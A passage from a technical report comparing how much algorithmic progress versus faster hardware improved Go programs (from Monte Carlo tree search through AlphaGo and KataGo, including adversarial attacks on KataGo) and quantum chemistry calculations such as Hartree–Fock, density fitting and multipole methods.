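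RAVE gave so much information about untried moves that MoGo played best with *C* set to zero, which removes the exploration term from the UCT formula. The term was also off by default in Pachi. However, the shared statistics can be misleading when a move works only if played immediately.

Programmers also improved the playouts. MoGo's playouts favoured moves that fitted hand-made patterns of nearby stones. Crazy Stone used about 30,000 automatically generated shapes in its playouts and to cut branches from the tree. A stronger playout policy does not always make a stronger program, because every playout repeats the same misjudgement if the policy is too predictable, and complicated rules take time to run.

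Baudiš and Gailly measured the value of such rules by removing them from Pachi one at a time. With 250,000 playouts per move on the full board, removing the patterns of 3 by 3 points lowered Pachi's rating by 502 Elo points (±36). Near that setting, they found that each doubling of playouts added about 100 points, so the patterns were worth about five doublings, or a factor of 32. This ignores the time the program spends matching patterns, because the test fixed the number of playouts. Removing the rules for capturing and rescuing groups caused an even larger drop. Pachi's programmers also tuned more than 80 parameters, and at most one experiment in ten brought a gain.

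### What a doubling of playouts is worth

The number of playouts is a good measure of compute within one program. For *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2010), Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues played MoGo against itself, giving one side twice as many playouts. The table lists their win rates and adds the corresponding rating leads.

| Playouts per move | Win rate, 9×9 | Elo lead, 9×9 | Win rate, 19×19 | Elo lead, 19×19 |
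|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

As in chess, self-play exaggerates the gains. When Baudiš and Gailly doubled Pachi's processor cores from one to two, it gained 380 points in self-play but only 150 against Fuego. They therefore tested Pachi against Fuego, keeping Fuego's playouts fixed and varying Pachi's from about 16,000 to 8 million a move. Each doubling of Pachi's playouts added about 100 points in the middle of this range and about 50 at the top.

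Grace reports similar results from a 2008 test of MoGo and a much weaker program, FatMan. Each doubling of playouts added around 100 points, and less at higher settings. MoGo with 64 playouts a move was about as strong as FatMan with 1,024, which is a 16-fold speed-up if a playout takes the same computation in both programs. This compares a good program with a poor one of the same period, so it does not measure progress over time.

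Extra playouts do not correct every mistake. Bourki and colleagues tested MoGo on a position that even a beginner can solve. It contained a capturing race, in which two groups each try to capture the other first. The race was already won, so the right move was elsewhere. MoGo played such a move in every trial with 1,000 playouts but in only 58% of trials with 30,000. The playouts evaluated the race incorrectly, and searching longer made MoGo more likely to act on that error.

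### About one stone a year

Grace concluded that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year over three decades. Her early evidence comes from the Ing challenges, which offered prizes to programs that could beat young trainee professionals, ranked around 6 dan, at progressively smaller handicaps. The smallest handicap at which programs could win fell by slightly less than a stone a year on average until the contest ended in 2000. It fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in another three. The available records don't include the programs' hardware or thinking time.

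Later evidence comes from KGS, an internet server where programs earn ranks by playing people. Zen19, a version of Zen, rose by close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013. For the years before programs played on KGS, Grace had estimates from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, but he warned that programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no reliable ranks.

### Reconstructing the estimate of half

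As in chess, Grace found the evidence consistent with hardware explaining around half of this progress. She did not publish the conversion from stones to Elo points or from years to doublings, so the calculation has to be reconstructed:

hardware's share = (Elo per doubling × doublings per year) / (Elo per stone × stones per year)

If programs improve by one stone a year, a stone is worth 100 Elo points, each doubling of computing power adds 100 points, and computing power doubles every two years, then faster hardware accounts for half of the improvement. But Baudiš and Gailly measured a handicap stone at about 70 points against Fuego, and said it would be worth more in self-play. The table shows how much hardware's share depends on these assumptions.

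| Elo per doubling | Elo per stone | Hardware's share, doubling every two years | Hardware's share, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 67% |
| 100 | 70 | 71% | 95% |
| 50 | 100 | 25% | 33% |
| 50 | 70 | 36% | 48% |

Half is a reasonable middle value, but a quarter and nine tenths are both possible. Also, every measurement of a doubling's effect comes from Monte Carlo programs. For most of the three decades, the best programs relied on hand-written knowledge instead, and Grace's data don't show how much those programs gained from faster machines.

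The calculation also assumes that the programs' hardware improved at the usual pace, but KGS let them run on any hardware. In a game from the *Forty-fourth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, a version of MoGo on a dual processor played Many Faces on a 32-core system with 24 times the power. At 50 to 100 points per doubling, that advantage is worth 230 to 460 points, or three to six and a half stones at 70 points per stone, which equals several years of average progress. Converting computing power to points is unreliable, though, because Many Faces played worse with more than 32 cores.

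Pachi is a cleaner example. It ranked 1 dan on a single PC with eight threads and 3 dan on a cluster of 64 machines with 22 threads each. On a chart of KGS ranks, this difference would look like two years of progress. The cluster also used its hardware less efficiently than a single machine. Going from 2 machines to 64 added 200 points against Fuego, only 40 per doubling.

The best programs may have gained hardware faster than assumed in the table. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power of Go programs had doubled every year since 1990. At that pace, every share in the two-year column would double, and the 71% share would become 143%, which is impossible. Their sample includes AlphaGo and its successors, which used far more hardware, so growth before AlphaGo was probably slower.

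In the regression by Thompson and colleagues, computing power explains 49% of the variation in Go ratings. As in chess, this is not a share of the progress, so it doesn't support Grace's estimate of half. Each tenfold increase in computing power is associated with 246 more rating points. Multiplying this by the yearly growth in computing power gives 74 points a year, or 88% of the 84 points that programs gained on average, though some of those 74 points probably came from better software.

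### Was 2006 a jump?

Monte Carlo tree search was a sudden change of method, but ratings on the full 19×19 board rose over time. The first version of Crazy Stone played badly on that board, and programs improved there as programmers added patterns, RAVE and more processors.

Go programs improved faster after Monte Carlo tree search was introduced. Gelly and colleagues put the strongest earlier programs at 6 kyu on KGS, while Zen had reached 4 dan by about the start of 2011. That is nine ranks in four and a half years, or two a year. If programs gained 30 ranks in 30 years, including these nine, they gained only about 0.8 a year in the rest of that time. The long-run average of one stone a year therefore includes several years at more than twice the earlier pace, and some of that acceleration probably came from larger machines.

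### The method on 1990s machines

No one seems to have run a swap test with a Monte Carlo program on a 1990s computer, but Pachi's speed allows a rough estimate. On one thread, with 500 seconds for a full-board game, Pachi ran about 5,000 playouts a move and was stronger than GNU Go. With an hour, it could have run about 36,000. Hyatt's chess program Crafty ran about 170 times faster per core on a processor from about 2010 than on an early Pentium. If the same ratio held for Pachi, it would have run about 210 playouts a move on an early Pentium with an hour for the game.

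That is roughly one playout for each legal move, so the tree would barely have grown past its first level. RAVE and good patterns would have helped, but MoGo's steep losses at low playout counts suggest such a program would have been weaker than GNU Go. Reaching 5,000 playouts would have taken four or five more doublings of speed, so a competitive full-board program would have become possible in the early 2000s, only a few years before the method appeared.

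On the 9×9 board, playouts are four to five times shorter and games are shorter by about the same factor, so the same Pentium could have run about 4,000 playouts a move, enough to build a useful tree. Monte Carlo tree search would therefore probably have helped on small boards ten years earlier if someone had thought of it. Developing it would have been harder than running it. Baudiš and Gailly played 5,000 games for most of their tests, and at an hour a game for Pachi alone, one such test would have taken a single Pentium almost seven months.

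## Go programs that learn with less computing, from AlphaGo on

AlphaGo, built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, kept Monte Carlo tree search but guided it with neural networks. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in 2017.

Go programs from AlphaGo on need compute for training as well as for play, and reducing the compute for one may increase the compute needed for the other.

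### Two networks and a search

AlphaGo's policy network estimates how likely a strong player would be to choose each legal move. DeepMind first trained it on human games and then improved it by having it play against itself. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from games the program had played against itself without search. As Wu explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the policy network's moves alone were good enough to train a decent value network.

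The search combines the two. Wu gives the selection rule for KataGo, a later program of the same type:

score = *V* + *c* × *P* × √*T* / (1 + *N*)

Here *V* is the average value of the positions found so far after a move, and *P* is the policy network's probability for the move. As in UCT, *N* is the number of playouts for the move and *T* is the number for the whole position. The constant *c* is 1.1 in KataGo.

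Suppose the program has made 100 playouts. Move A has a probability of 50%, an average value of 0.55 and 60 playouts, so it scores 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64. Move B has a probability of 20%, an average value of 0.50 and 9 playouts, so it scores 0.50 + 0.22 = 0.72, and the search tries B next. A third move with a probability of 0.1% and no playouts scores only 0.51, even if the program assumes a value of 0.50 for it. Most of the 200 or so legal moves in a Go position are like this one, so the search runs almost no playouts on them.

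AlphaGo evaluated each new position partly with the value network and partly with a quick playout to the end of the game. Its successors use only the network. In those programs, a "playout" means adding one position to the tree and estimating its value with the network.

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui trained for about four weeks on 50 GPUs and played on 176 GPUs and 1,202 ordinary processors. Against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, and against Ke Jie it needed only a single machine with four TPUs. Changes in training compute are harder to trace, because Hernandez and Brown did not have enough information to estimate it for the Lee Sedol version and DeepMind gave no comparable figures for the version that beat Ke Jie.

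Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 75 times as many processors against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used against Kasparov, and about 7,500 times the computing power. They seem to have compared about 2,250 processors with Deep Blue's 30 main ones. The processor ratio is unreliable because these counts leave out Deep Blue's 480 chess chips and don't match AlphaGo's 48 TPUs.

### Learning from self-play alone

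AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games. It had one network with two outputs, one for move probabilities and one for the expected winner. The program began by playing at random. In each training cycle, it played games against itself, using the search to choose its moves. DeepMind then trained the first output to predict how the search had distributed its playouts among the moves, and the second to predict who had won. The improved network guided the search in the next cycle.

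The cycle works because the network plays better with search than alone, so it always has a stronger player to imitate. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the program. *Learning to Play* compares this to a curriculum that runs from easy examples to hard ones. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi in the same way.

Self-play takes a lot of computation because every training game requires a search at every move. Wu puts AlphaZero's main Go run at 5,000 TPUs for several days, or about 41 TPU-years. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) gives roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours, or about 171 TPU-years. Both cite the same DeepMind paper. With 5,000 TPUs, the lower figure would mean three days of training and the higher one twelve and a half.

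### The eightfold estimate

Hernandez and Brown estimated that AlphaZero needed an eighth of the training compute that AlphaGo Zero had needed for the same strength about a year earlier. An earlier OpenAI analysis had put AlphaZero's total training compute 4.4 times lower. AlphaZero also reached AlphaGo Zero's level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so the calculation is

4.4 × (700,000 / 390,000) ≈ 8

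An eightfold gain in a year means that the compute needed halved every four months, compared with every 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. They warn against treating the two rates alike, because the Go result covers a short period and comes mostly from one research group, whereas a large scientific community produced the gains in image recognition.

The estimate also depends on AlphaZero's total training compute, and the two published figures above differ by a factor of four. If the OpenAI analysis was based on a number close to the lower figure, using the higher one would reduce the gain from eightfold to about twofold.

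However, a comparison between two strong programs leaves out the progress that made strong programs possible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that simply scaling up DQN, DeepMind's earlier system for learning video games, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to reach the same level, though nobody has tested this.

### KataGo, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero

KataGo is the best-documented case of a Go program that learned with less compute. David Wu developed it at the trading firm Jane Street and described every change he made to AlphaZero's method. He mainly compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero.

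| | ELF OpenGo | KataGo, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| V100 GPUs | 2,000 | about 27 |
| Days of training | 13–14 | 19 |
| GPU-years | 74 | 1.4 |

The ratio is about 50. Both projects used the same type of GPU, so faster chips cannot explain the difference, but one project may have used its GPUs more fully than the other. Wu therefore estimated how many times each program ran its network during self-play, adjusted for network size, and again found a factor of about 50.

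KataGo's final network was the same size as ELF's. With 1,600 playouts a move for both sides, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF, a lead of 69 Elo points (±36). With 7.5 seconds a move on one GPU, it won 254 of 400, a lead of 96 points (±37). The factor of 50 is therefore a saving in training compute, since the two programs used roughly the same compute to play.

KataGo was about 10 times as efficient as Leela Zero, which volunteers had trained over several years. This comparison is rougher. Leela Zero's final network had twice as many layers as KataGo's, which made it stronger at an equal number of playouts. It also learned from games generated with ELF's networks, and Wu did not count the computing behind them. Both differences favour Leela Zero, but bugs slowed the first 10% to 15% of its training.

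By Wu's measure, Leela Zero also seems to have learned more efficiently than ELF. Part of the factor of 50 may therefore reflect waste in ELF's training, since ELF spread the work over 2,000 GPUs to finish in two weeks. A factor of 10 is the safer estimate of KataGo's advance over the best open alternative of the time.

KataGo's developer enlarged its network in four stages during the 19-day training run, because small networks learn the basics with less computing. The network reached the level of a strong professional in less than two days and was superhuman after seven and a half.

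### How KataGo saved compute

**Varied search budgets.** The network's value output learns from only one result per game, so it benefits from many games with short searches. The policy output benefits from long searches, because a short one rarely finds anything the network did not already suggest. KataGo therefore made a full search of 600 nodes on a random quarter of the turns and a quick search of 100 nodes on the rest, and trained only on the fully searched positions. Compared with a full search on every turn, this reduced the average from 600 nodes to 225, so the same compute produced about 2.7 times as many games but a third fewer fully searched positions. Wu later raised the budgets to 1,000 and 200 nodes.

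**Forced playouts and target pruning.** AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities in self-play so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves. The search drops those that look bad at first, even though they might have turned out well. KataGo therefore gives every move the search tries at least √(2 × *P* × *T*) playouts, where *P* is the move's probability and *T* is the total number of playouts. With 600 playouts, a move with a probability of 2% gets about five. Most of these moves are bad, and the network would learn to recommend them if it copied the search. To prevent this, KataGo subtracts the extra playouts from the training data unless the move proved good.

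KataGo's network uses **global pooling** layers in several places to calculate averages and maximum values over the whole board and pass them to every point. Without these layers, the network would process the board only through small local windows, as AlphaZero's does, and information from one corner would take many layers to reach another. This helps because distant fights in Go often affect each other. For example, when the rule against repetition stops a player from immediately recapturing a stone, the player first has to make a threat somewhere else.

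KataGo also learns to predict the opponent's next move. It never uses this prediction in play, but the extra task helps the network learn.

AlphaZero's network learns from a lost game only that something went wrong. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. If KataGo lost because it misjudged one corner, its largest errors in predicting ownership are in that corner, so the network needs fewer examples to correct the mistake.

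KataGo's network receives some Go-specific facts about the position that AlphaZero's had to learn, including how close each group of stones is to capture and whether a ladder, a running sequence of threats, would capture it. Two small rules also shorten the end of each training game.

### What each technique contributed

Wu measured the effect of each technique by leaving it out of a training run of about two days. The table gives the rating each run reached with the same self-play compute, and how many times as much training the program needed to reach that rating without the technique as with it.

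| Technique left out | Elo rating | Training needed | Uses knowledge of Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | 1.00 | – |
| Varied search budgets | 1242 | 1.37 | No |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | 1276 | 1.25 | No |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 1.60 | No |
| Predicting the reply | 1255 | 1.30 | No |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65 | Yes |
| Go-specific inputs and rules | 1168 | 1.55 | Yes |

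Each technique alone cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The factors multiply to 3.6 for the four general techniques, 2.6 for the two that use knowledge of Go, and 9.1 for all six. Wu counts the ownership and score targets as specific to Go, but he thinks the idea behind them is general, and that a network should learn better if it also predicts the smaller outcomes that a result depends on.

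The speed-ups measured for the six techniques in the ablation runs multiply to 9.1, which is smaller than the 50-fold saving over ELF by a factor of more than five. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in infrastructure and implementation. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the techniques work independently. Wu did not test this by running KataGo with all six removed at once.

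A technique is "general" here if it does not need the rules of Go, though it may still work better in some games than in others. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which drew on several of KataGo's ideas, points out that Go and chess may require different splits of compute between finishing more games and searching more positions thoroughly.

### KataGo from 2019 to 2026

KataGo's next major run began in December 2019 and, according to the project's history, took 12 to 14 days to pass the strength of the 19-day run. If the hardware was the same, better training cut the compute needed by another factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. The run continued for about five months and ended more than 700 points stronger than the earlier one.

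Much of KataGo's later strength came from more training compute. Its strongest network in 2022 had taken more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days to train, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). That is about 30 times the 513 GPU-days of the 2019 run. Volunteers have supplied the computers since November 2020. By April 2024 the KataGo site listed 1,092 contributors and nearly 60 million training games, compared with 4.2 million games in the 2019 run.

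The design of the network has changed too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It learned more slowly than KataGo's usual design and played worse when both used the same amount of computing during play. But KataGo's developers have since described their own transformers as generally much stronger for the same compute. According to the KataGo site in September 2026, training with the new models was going quickly and well, and they were probably not yet as strong as they should be.

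### Exchanging training for search

A Go program can gain strength from longer training or from more search during play, so its developers can substitute one for the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one replaces the other in the game of Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The game is much simpler than Go, and its board is easy to resize.

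Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training. Each version played 1,024 games against every other version for the same board size. The training took about 500 GPU-hours in total. The best versions matched MoHex, a Hex program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

As programs improved from random to perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, whatever the size of the board. That is 150 points per doubling, so a program with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two thirds of the games. Perfect play required seven times as much compute with each step up in board size.

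Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes per move on the 9×9 board. **With ten times as much training compute, a program could reach the same rating using about one-fifteenth of the compute during play**, for example by searching 10 nodes per move instead of 150. This trade-off ends at one node per move, the minimum a program can search.

The exchange saves compute overall only if the program will play enough. Ten times the training adds nine times the original training compute, while the shorter search saves 14/15 of the compute used for playing. Total compute therefore falls if playing would otherwise have used more than about 9.6 times the original training compute. Longer training makes sense for a program that will serve millions of users, but more search is better for one that will play a single match.

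Jones had expected search to need less computing than training, because a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. The 10-to-15 ratio comes from small boards and may differ in Go. Part of the pattern holds in other small games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites experiments with Connect Four and Pentago in which strength rose similarly with training compute.

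Those experiments come from *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which also compares its results with DeepMind's programs. If the same law holds for Go, chess and shogi, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger with the same training compute by using networks up to 100 times larger. But a larger network takes more compute to evaluate each position, so a smaller one may be the better choice when time per move is limited.

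### Programs trained to beat KataGo

All these speed-ups are measured using ratings from games against ordinary opponents, and a highly rated program can still have serious weaknesses. An early sign of this was that every modern program failed a famous Go problem. Self-play makes programs very good at ordinary games, as Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains, but this problem was far from ordinary. Wu therefore trained KataGo only on this problem for a week, using 28 GPUs.

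Wang and colleagues looked systematically for weaknesses in KataGo by training adversaries, programs meant only to beat one particular opponent. An adversary learns by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search uses KataGo's own network to predict the replies. The simplest adversary was trained with only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

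After blocking this trick, Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures it, because KataGo does not detect the danger in time. This adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 nodes a move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of its games when it searched 10 million nodes a move, using about 2,400 times as much compute.

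The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because under Elo the higher-rated player is always the favourite. Human experts have learned the adversary's method and used it, without a computer's help, to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs. ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero have the same weakness, so KataGo's shortcuts in training are probably not the cause.

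Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- **Training on examples.** From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions that people had set up to show the attack.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and went through nine such rounds.
- **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer.

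The first two defences worked well against attacks the program had already faced, but all three failed against adversaries trained to beat the defended program.

| Defended program | Nodes per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on examples, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
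| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. All the other attacks were variations on the ring. People see little difference between these variations and can defend against any of them, but KataGo had to learn to defend against each one almost from scratch.

The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks. The adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 nodes won only 4% at 4,096, and the one that won 42% at 65,536 nodes took 26% as much compute to train as the defended program. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program safe, but no one can say how much training compute that would take until someone trains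 such a program. The 50-fold saving applies only to strength against ordinary opponents.

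## Hartree–Fock and density functional calculations with fewer operations

Two chemistry programs that apply the same method to the same molecule should compute the same energy to many decimal places. This makes it easier than in chess or Go to compare how much computation programs need to reach the same result, although some of the largest reductions in computation change the energy slightly.

### Electrons, orbitals and basis functions

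A quantum chemistry program calculates how a molecule's electrons behave when the atomic nuclei are in given positions. Its main result is the energy. Chemists compare the energies of different arrangements of the nuclei to predict a molecule's shape and how much energy a reaction needs to start. The energy follows from the Schrödinger equation, but because every electron repels every other, programs can solve the equation almost exactly only for very small systems.

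The Hartree–Fock method treats each electron as if it moved in the average field of all the others. Each electron occupies an orbital, a function that describes where it is likely to be. The program builds every orbital as a weighted sum of *N* fixed basis functions, usually bell-shaped curves called Gaussians, centred on the nuclei. Chemists choose a ready-made basis set, such as 6-31G(d) or def2-TZVP. Larger sets describe the electrons better but take more computation.

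The field and the orbitals depend on each other, so the program has to calculate them repeatedly. It starts with a guess at the orbitals, calculates the field they produce and records it in an *N*-by-*N* table called the Fock matrix. It then obtains new orbitals by diagonalising the matrix, a standard operation whose number of steps grows as *N*³. It repeats this process until the energy no longer changes, often after ten or twenty iterations.

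Two parts of the field take many operations to compute. The Coulomb part is the ordinary repulsion between clouds of electric charge. The exchange part is a quantum correction that arises because electrons are indistinguishable.

Hartree–Fock ignores how electrons avoid one another from moment to moment and often misses chemical accuracy. Density functional theory (DFT) follows the same cycle but adds a formula, the functional, that uses the electron density to estimate what Hartree–Fock leaves out. DFT usually comes closer to chemical accuracy with a similar amount of computation, but *Shifting sands of hardware and software in exascale quantum mechanical simulations* (Shinde, Filippi and colleagues, 2025) points out that its accuracy depends on the functional. Many functionals also include some Hartree–Fock exchange, so most of the savings below help both methods.

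### Up to a trillion integrals

To calculate the repulsion, the program needs two-electron integrals. Garniron, Applencourt and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum Package 2.0*, define them as

(*pq*|*rs*) = ∬ *φ*<sub>*p*</sub>(**r**<sub>1</sub>) *φ*<sub>*q*</sub>(**r**<sub>1</sub>) (1/*r*<sub>12</sub>) *φ*<sub>*r*</sub>(**r**<sub>2</sub>) *φ*<sub>*s*</sub>(**r**<sub>2</sub>) d**r**<sub>1</sub> d**r**<sub>2</sub>

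The product of functions *p* and *q* forms one cloud of charge, the product of *r* and *s* forms another, and the integral adds up the repulsion between the two clouds over all positions of the two electrons. Each of the four labels can be any of the *N* basis functions, so there are *N*⁴ integrals.

Swapping *p* with *q*, *r* with *s*, or the first pair with the second leaves an integral's value unchanged, so up to eight integrals share one value. There are *M* = *N*(*N* + 1)/2 different pairs, and therefore *M*(*M* + 1)/2 different integrals.

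| Basis functions | All integrals | Different integrals | Storage at 8 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 12.8 million | 0.1 gigabytes |
| 1,000 | 1 trillion | 125 billion | 1,000 gigabytes |

Using the symmetry saves a factor of almost eight and leaves the answer unchanged, but the number of integrals still grows as *N*⁴. A thousand functions is not many, since a chain of 40 units of the amino acid glycine has 927 even in STO-3G, one of the smallest basis sets.

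### Faster formulas and recomputed integrals

The first way to save work is to calculate each integral with fewer operations. Rys quadrature, from 1976, turns the six-dimensional integral into a short sum, in which each term is a product of three simpler integrals, one for each direction in space. An integral over four spherical functions needs one term, one over four dumbbell-shaped p functions needs three, and one over four of the more complicated f functions needs seven (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *Introducing GPU-acceleration into the Python-based Simulations of Chemistry Framework*). The sum is exact, so the answer is unchanged apart from rounding.

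A later formula, which Martin Head-Gordon and John Pople published in 1988, reduces the work when each basis function is a sum of Gaussians. If all four functions in an integral are sums of three Gaussians, the integral combines 3⁴, or 81, simpler ones, so moving steps out of the innermost loop saves work, again without changing the answer.

Programs that do the same job still differ in speed. Li and colleagues used two programs to run ten Hartree–Fock iterations for a chain of 120 glycine units in the 6-31G(d) basis on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Their own program, GPU4PySCF, took 240 seconds, and QUICK took 963 seconds, about four times as long. Both programs were current, so this difference does not measure progress over time.

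The next technique, recomputing the integrals in every iteration instead of storing them, increases the number of operations. Ten iterations require up to ten times as many integral evaluations, so the speed-up factor, measured in operations, is below one. But recomputing avoids storing a terabyte of integrals for 1,000 basis functions, and it can still save time. As Garniron and colleagues recall, supercomputers in the 1990s had little memory and slow disks, and memory access later improved more slowly than arithmetic.

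### Skipping negligible integrals

Gaussians fade quickly with distance, so the product of two functions on distant atoms is close to zero everywhere, and so is every integral that contains it. A program can recognise these integrals without calculating them, because the Schwarz inequality sets an upper limit on their size:

|(*pq*|*rs*)| ≤ √(*pq*|*pq*) × √(*rs*|*rs*)

The program calculates one square root for each pair of functions, then multiplies the roots for two pairs to get an upper limit on their integral. If the roots are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, the integral cannot exceed 10⁻¹², and a program with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ skips it. GPU4PySCF also accounts for how much each function contributes to the current orbitals, so it can skip some larger integrals that would hardly affect the field.

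In a large enough molecule, each function overlaps noticeably with only a limited number of neighbours, say 50. With 1,000 functions, that leaves 50,000 pairs and 2.5 billion integrals, a 400th of the original trillion. With 10,000 functions, the number of integrals falls by a factor of 40,000. The number now grows as *N*², and leaving out the other pairs changes the answer only within a tolerance the user can tighten.

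Li and colleagues' timings of PySCF, an open-source chemistry program, on 32 processor threads show the effect. Lengthening the glycine chain from 30 units to 120 raised the number of functions in the 6-31G(d) basis from 1,878 to 7,458. Ten iterations then took 12,702 seconds instead of 477, or 27 times as long. With *N*⁴ scaling, they would have taken about 250 times as long. Across three basis sets, PySCF's scaling exponent was between 2.2 and 2.4.

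### Density fitting

Density fitting replaces each product of two basis functions with a weighted sum of auxiliary functions. Huang, Shao and Hammond (2026), in *Accelerating Density Fitting with Adaptive-precision and 8-bit Integer on AI Accelerators*, write the approximation as

(*ij*|*kl*) ≈ Σ<sub>*p*,*q*</sub> (*ij*|*p*) (*J*<sup>−1</sup>)<sub>*pq*</sub> (*q*|*kl*)

where *p* and *q* are now auxiliary functions and *J* contains the repulsion between them. Integrals with three labels take the place of integrals with four. With 1,000 basis functions and 3,000 auxiliary functions, there are 1.5 billion different three-label integrals, compared with 125 billion of the original kind. The energy is now an approximation, and its error depends on how well the auxiliary functions can reproduce the products.

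Fitting helps the Coulomb part more than the exchange part. By Huang and colleagues' count, the ratio of exchange operations to Coulomb operations is at least the number of occupied orbitals. The number of exchange operations is proportional to *N*² × auxiliary functions × occupied orbitals. All three factors grow with the size of the molecule, so the operation count for fitted exchange grows as *N*⁴, faster than for exact exchange with screening.

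In *The Python Simulations of Chemistry Framework*, Sun, Hermes and colleagues (2026) measured the point at which one method becomes faster than the other. They ran Hartree–Fock calculations on straight chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached, using the same type of 96-core AMD machine throughout. All runs used fitting for the Coulomb part, so only the exchange method differed.

| Carbon atoms | Basis set | Exact exchange, seconds per iteration | Fitted exchange | Seminumerical exchange |
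|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | def2-TZVP | 2.8 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 40 | def2-TZVP | 9.1 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| 80 | def2-TZVP | 33.2 | 89.2 | 26.2 |
| 20 | def2-QZVPPD | 71.8 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
| 40 | def2-QZVPPD | 323.3 | 96.0 | 58.2 |

In the smaller basis, fitting is almost twice as fast as exact exchange for 20 carbon atoms, equally fast for 40 and 2.7 times slower for 80. In the larger basis, it is 6.9 times faster for 20 atoms and 3.4 times faster for 40. Fitting does relatively better in a larger basis because the number of occupied orbitals stays the same for a given molecule. When chemists add basis functions, the computation needed for fitted exchange therefore grows roughly as *N*³, while the number of exact integrals grows as *N*⁴ unless screening removes them.

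The gain also depends on which result the chemist wants. To find a molecule's shape, a program needs the forces on the nuclei. For 20 carbon atoms in the larger basis, calculating these forces took 941 seconds with exact exchange and 45 seconds with fitting, a factor of 21.

Seminumerical exchange integrates over one electron's position with a formula and over the other's by summing values at grid points. This is also an approximation, but users can adjust the error tolerances for its screening. From 20 to 80 carbon atoms in the smaller basis, its computing time grew as the number of atoms to the power of about 1.5, compared with 1.8 for exact exchange and 2.9 for fitting.

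The time per iteration does not include the time spent preparing a calculation, which can be long. In a crystal calculation reported in *Fast and Scalable GPU-Accelerated Quantum Chemistry for Periodic Systems with Gaussian Orbitals* (2024), PySCF spent 8,224 seconds setting up the fitting on 32 processor threads and then 56 seconds on each iteration. The set-up took as long as 147 iterations, and the computation it required grew as the cube of the system's size. *Enhancing PySCF-based Quantum Chemistry Simulations with Modern Hardware, Algorithms, and Python Tools* (2025) calls fitting infeasible for molecules with more than about 1,000 atoms or 10,000 basis functions, because exchange requires too much computation.

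### Distant charges and linear scaling

Screening leaves about *N*² Coulomb integrals because two compact clouds of charge repel each other noticeably even at opposite ends of the molecule, so the program cannot skip the integrals for distant pairs.

The fast multipole method treats distant clouds in groups. It divides space into boxes and summarises the charge in each box with a short list of numbers that describe the total charge, how far it leans to one side, and finer details of its shape. If two distant boxes contain 1,000 clouds each, calculating every repulsion between them takes a million interactions. With 121 numbers per box, the program can instead combine the two lists with about 15,000 multiplications, and it can reuse each list for every other distant box. The method uses larger boxes at greater distances, so the total work grows roughly in proportion to *N*. The result is approximate,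 but longer lists reduce the error and can keep it within a set tolerance.

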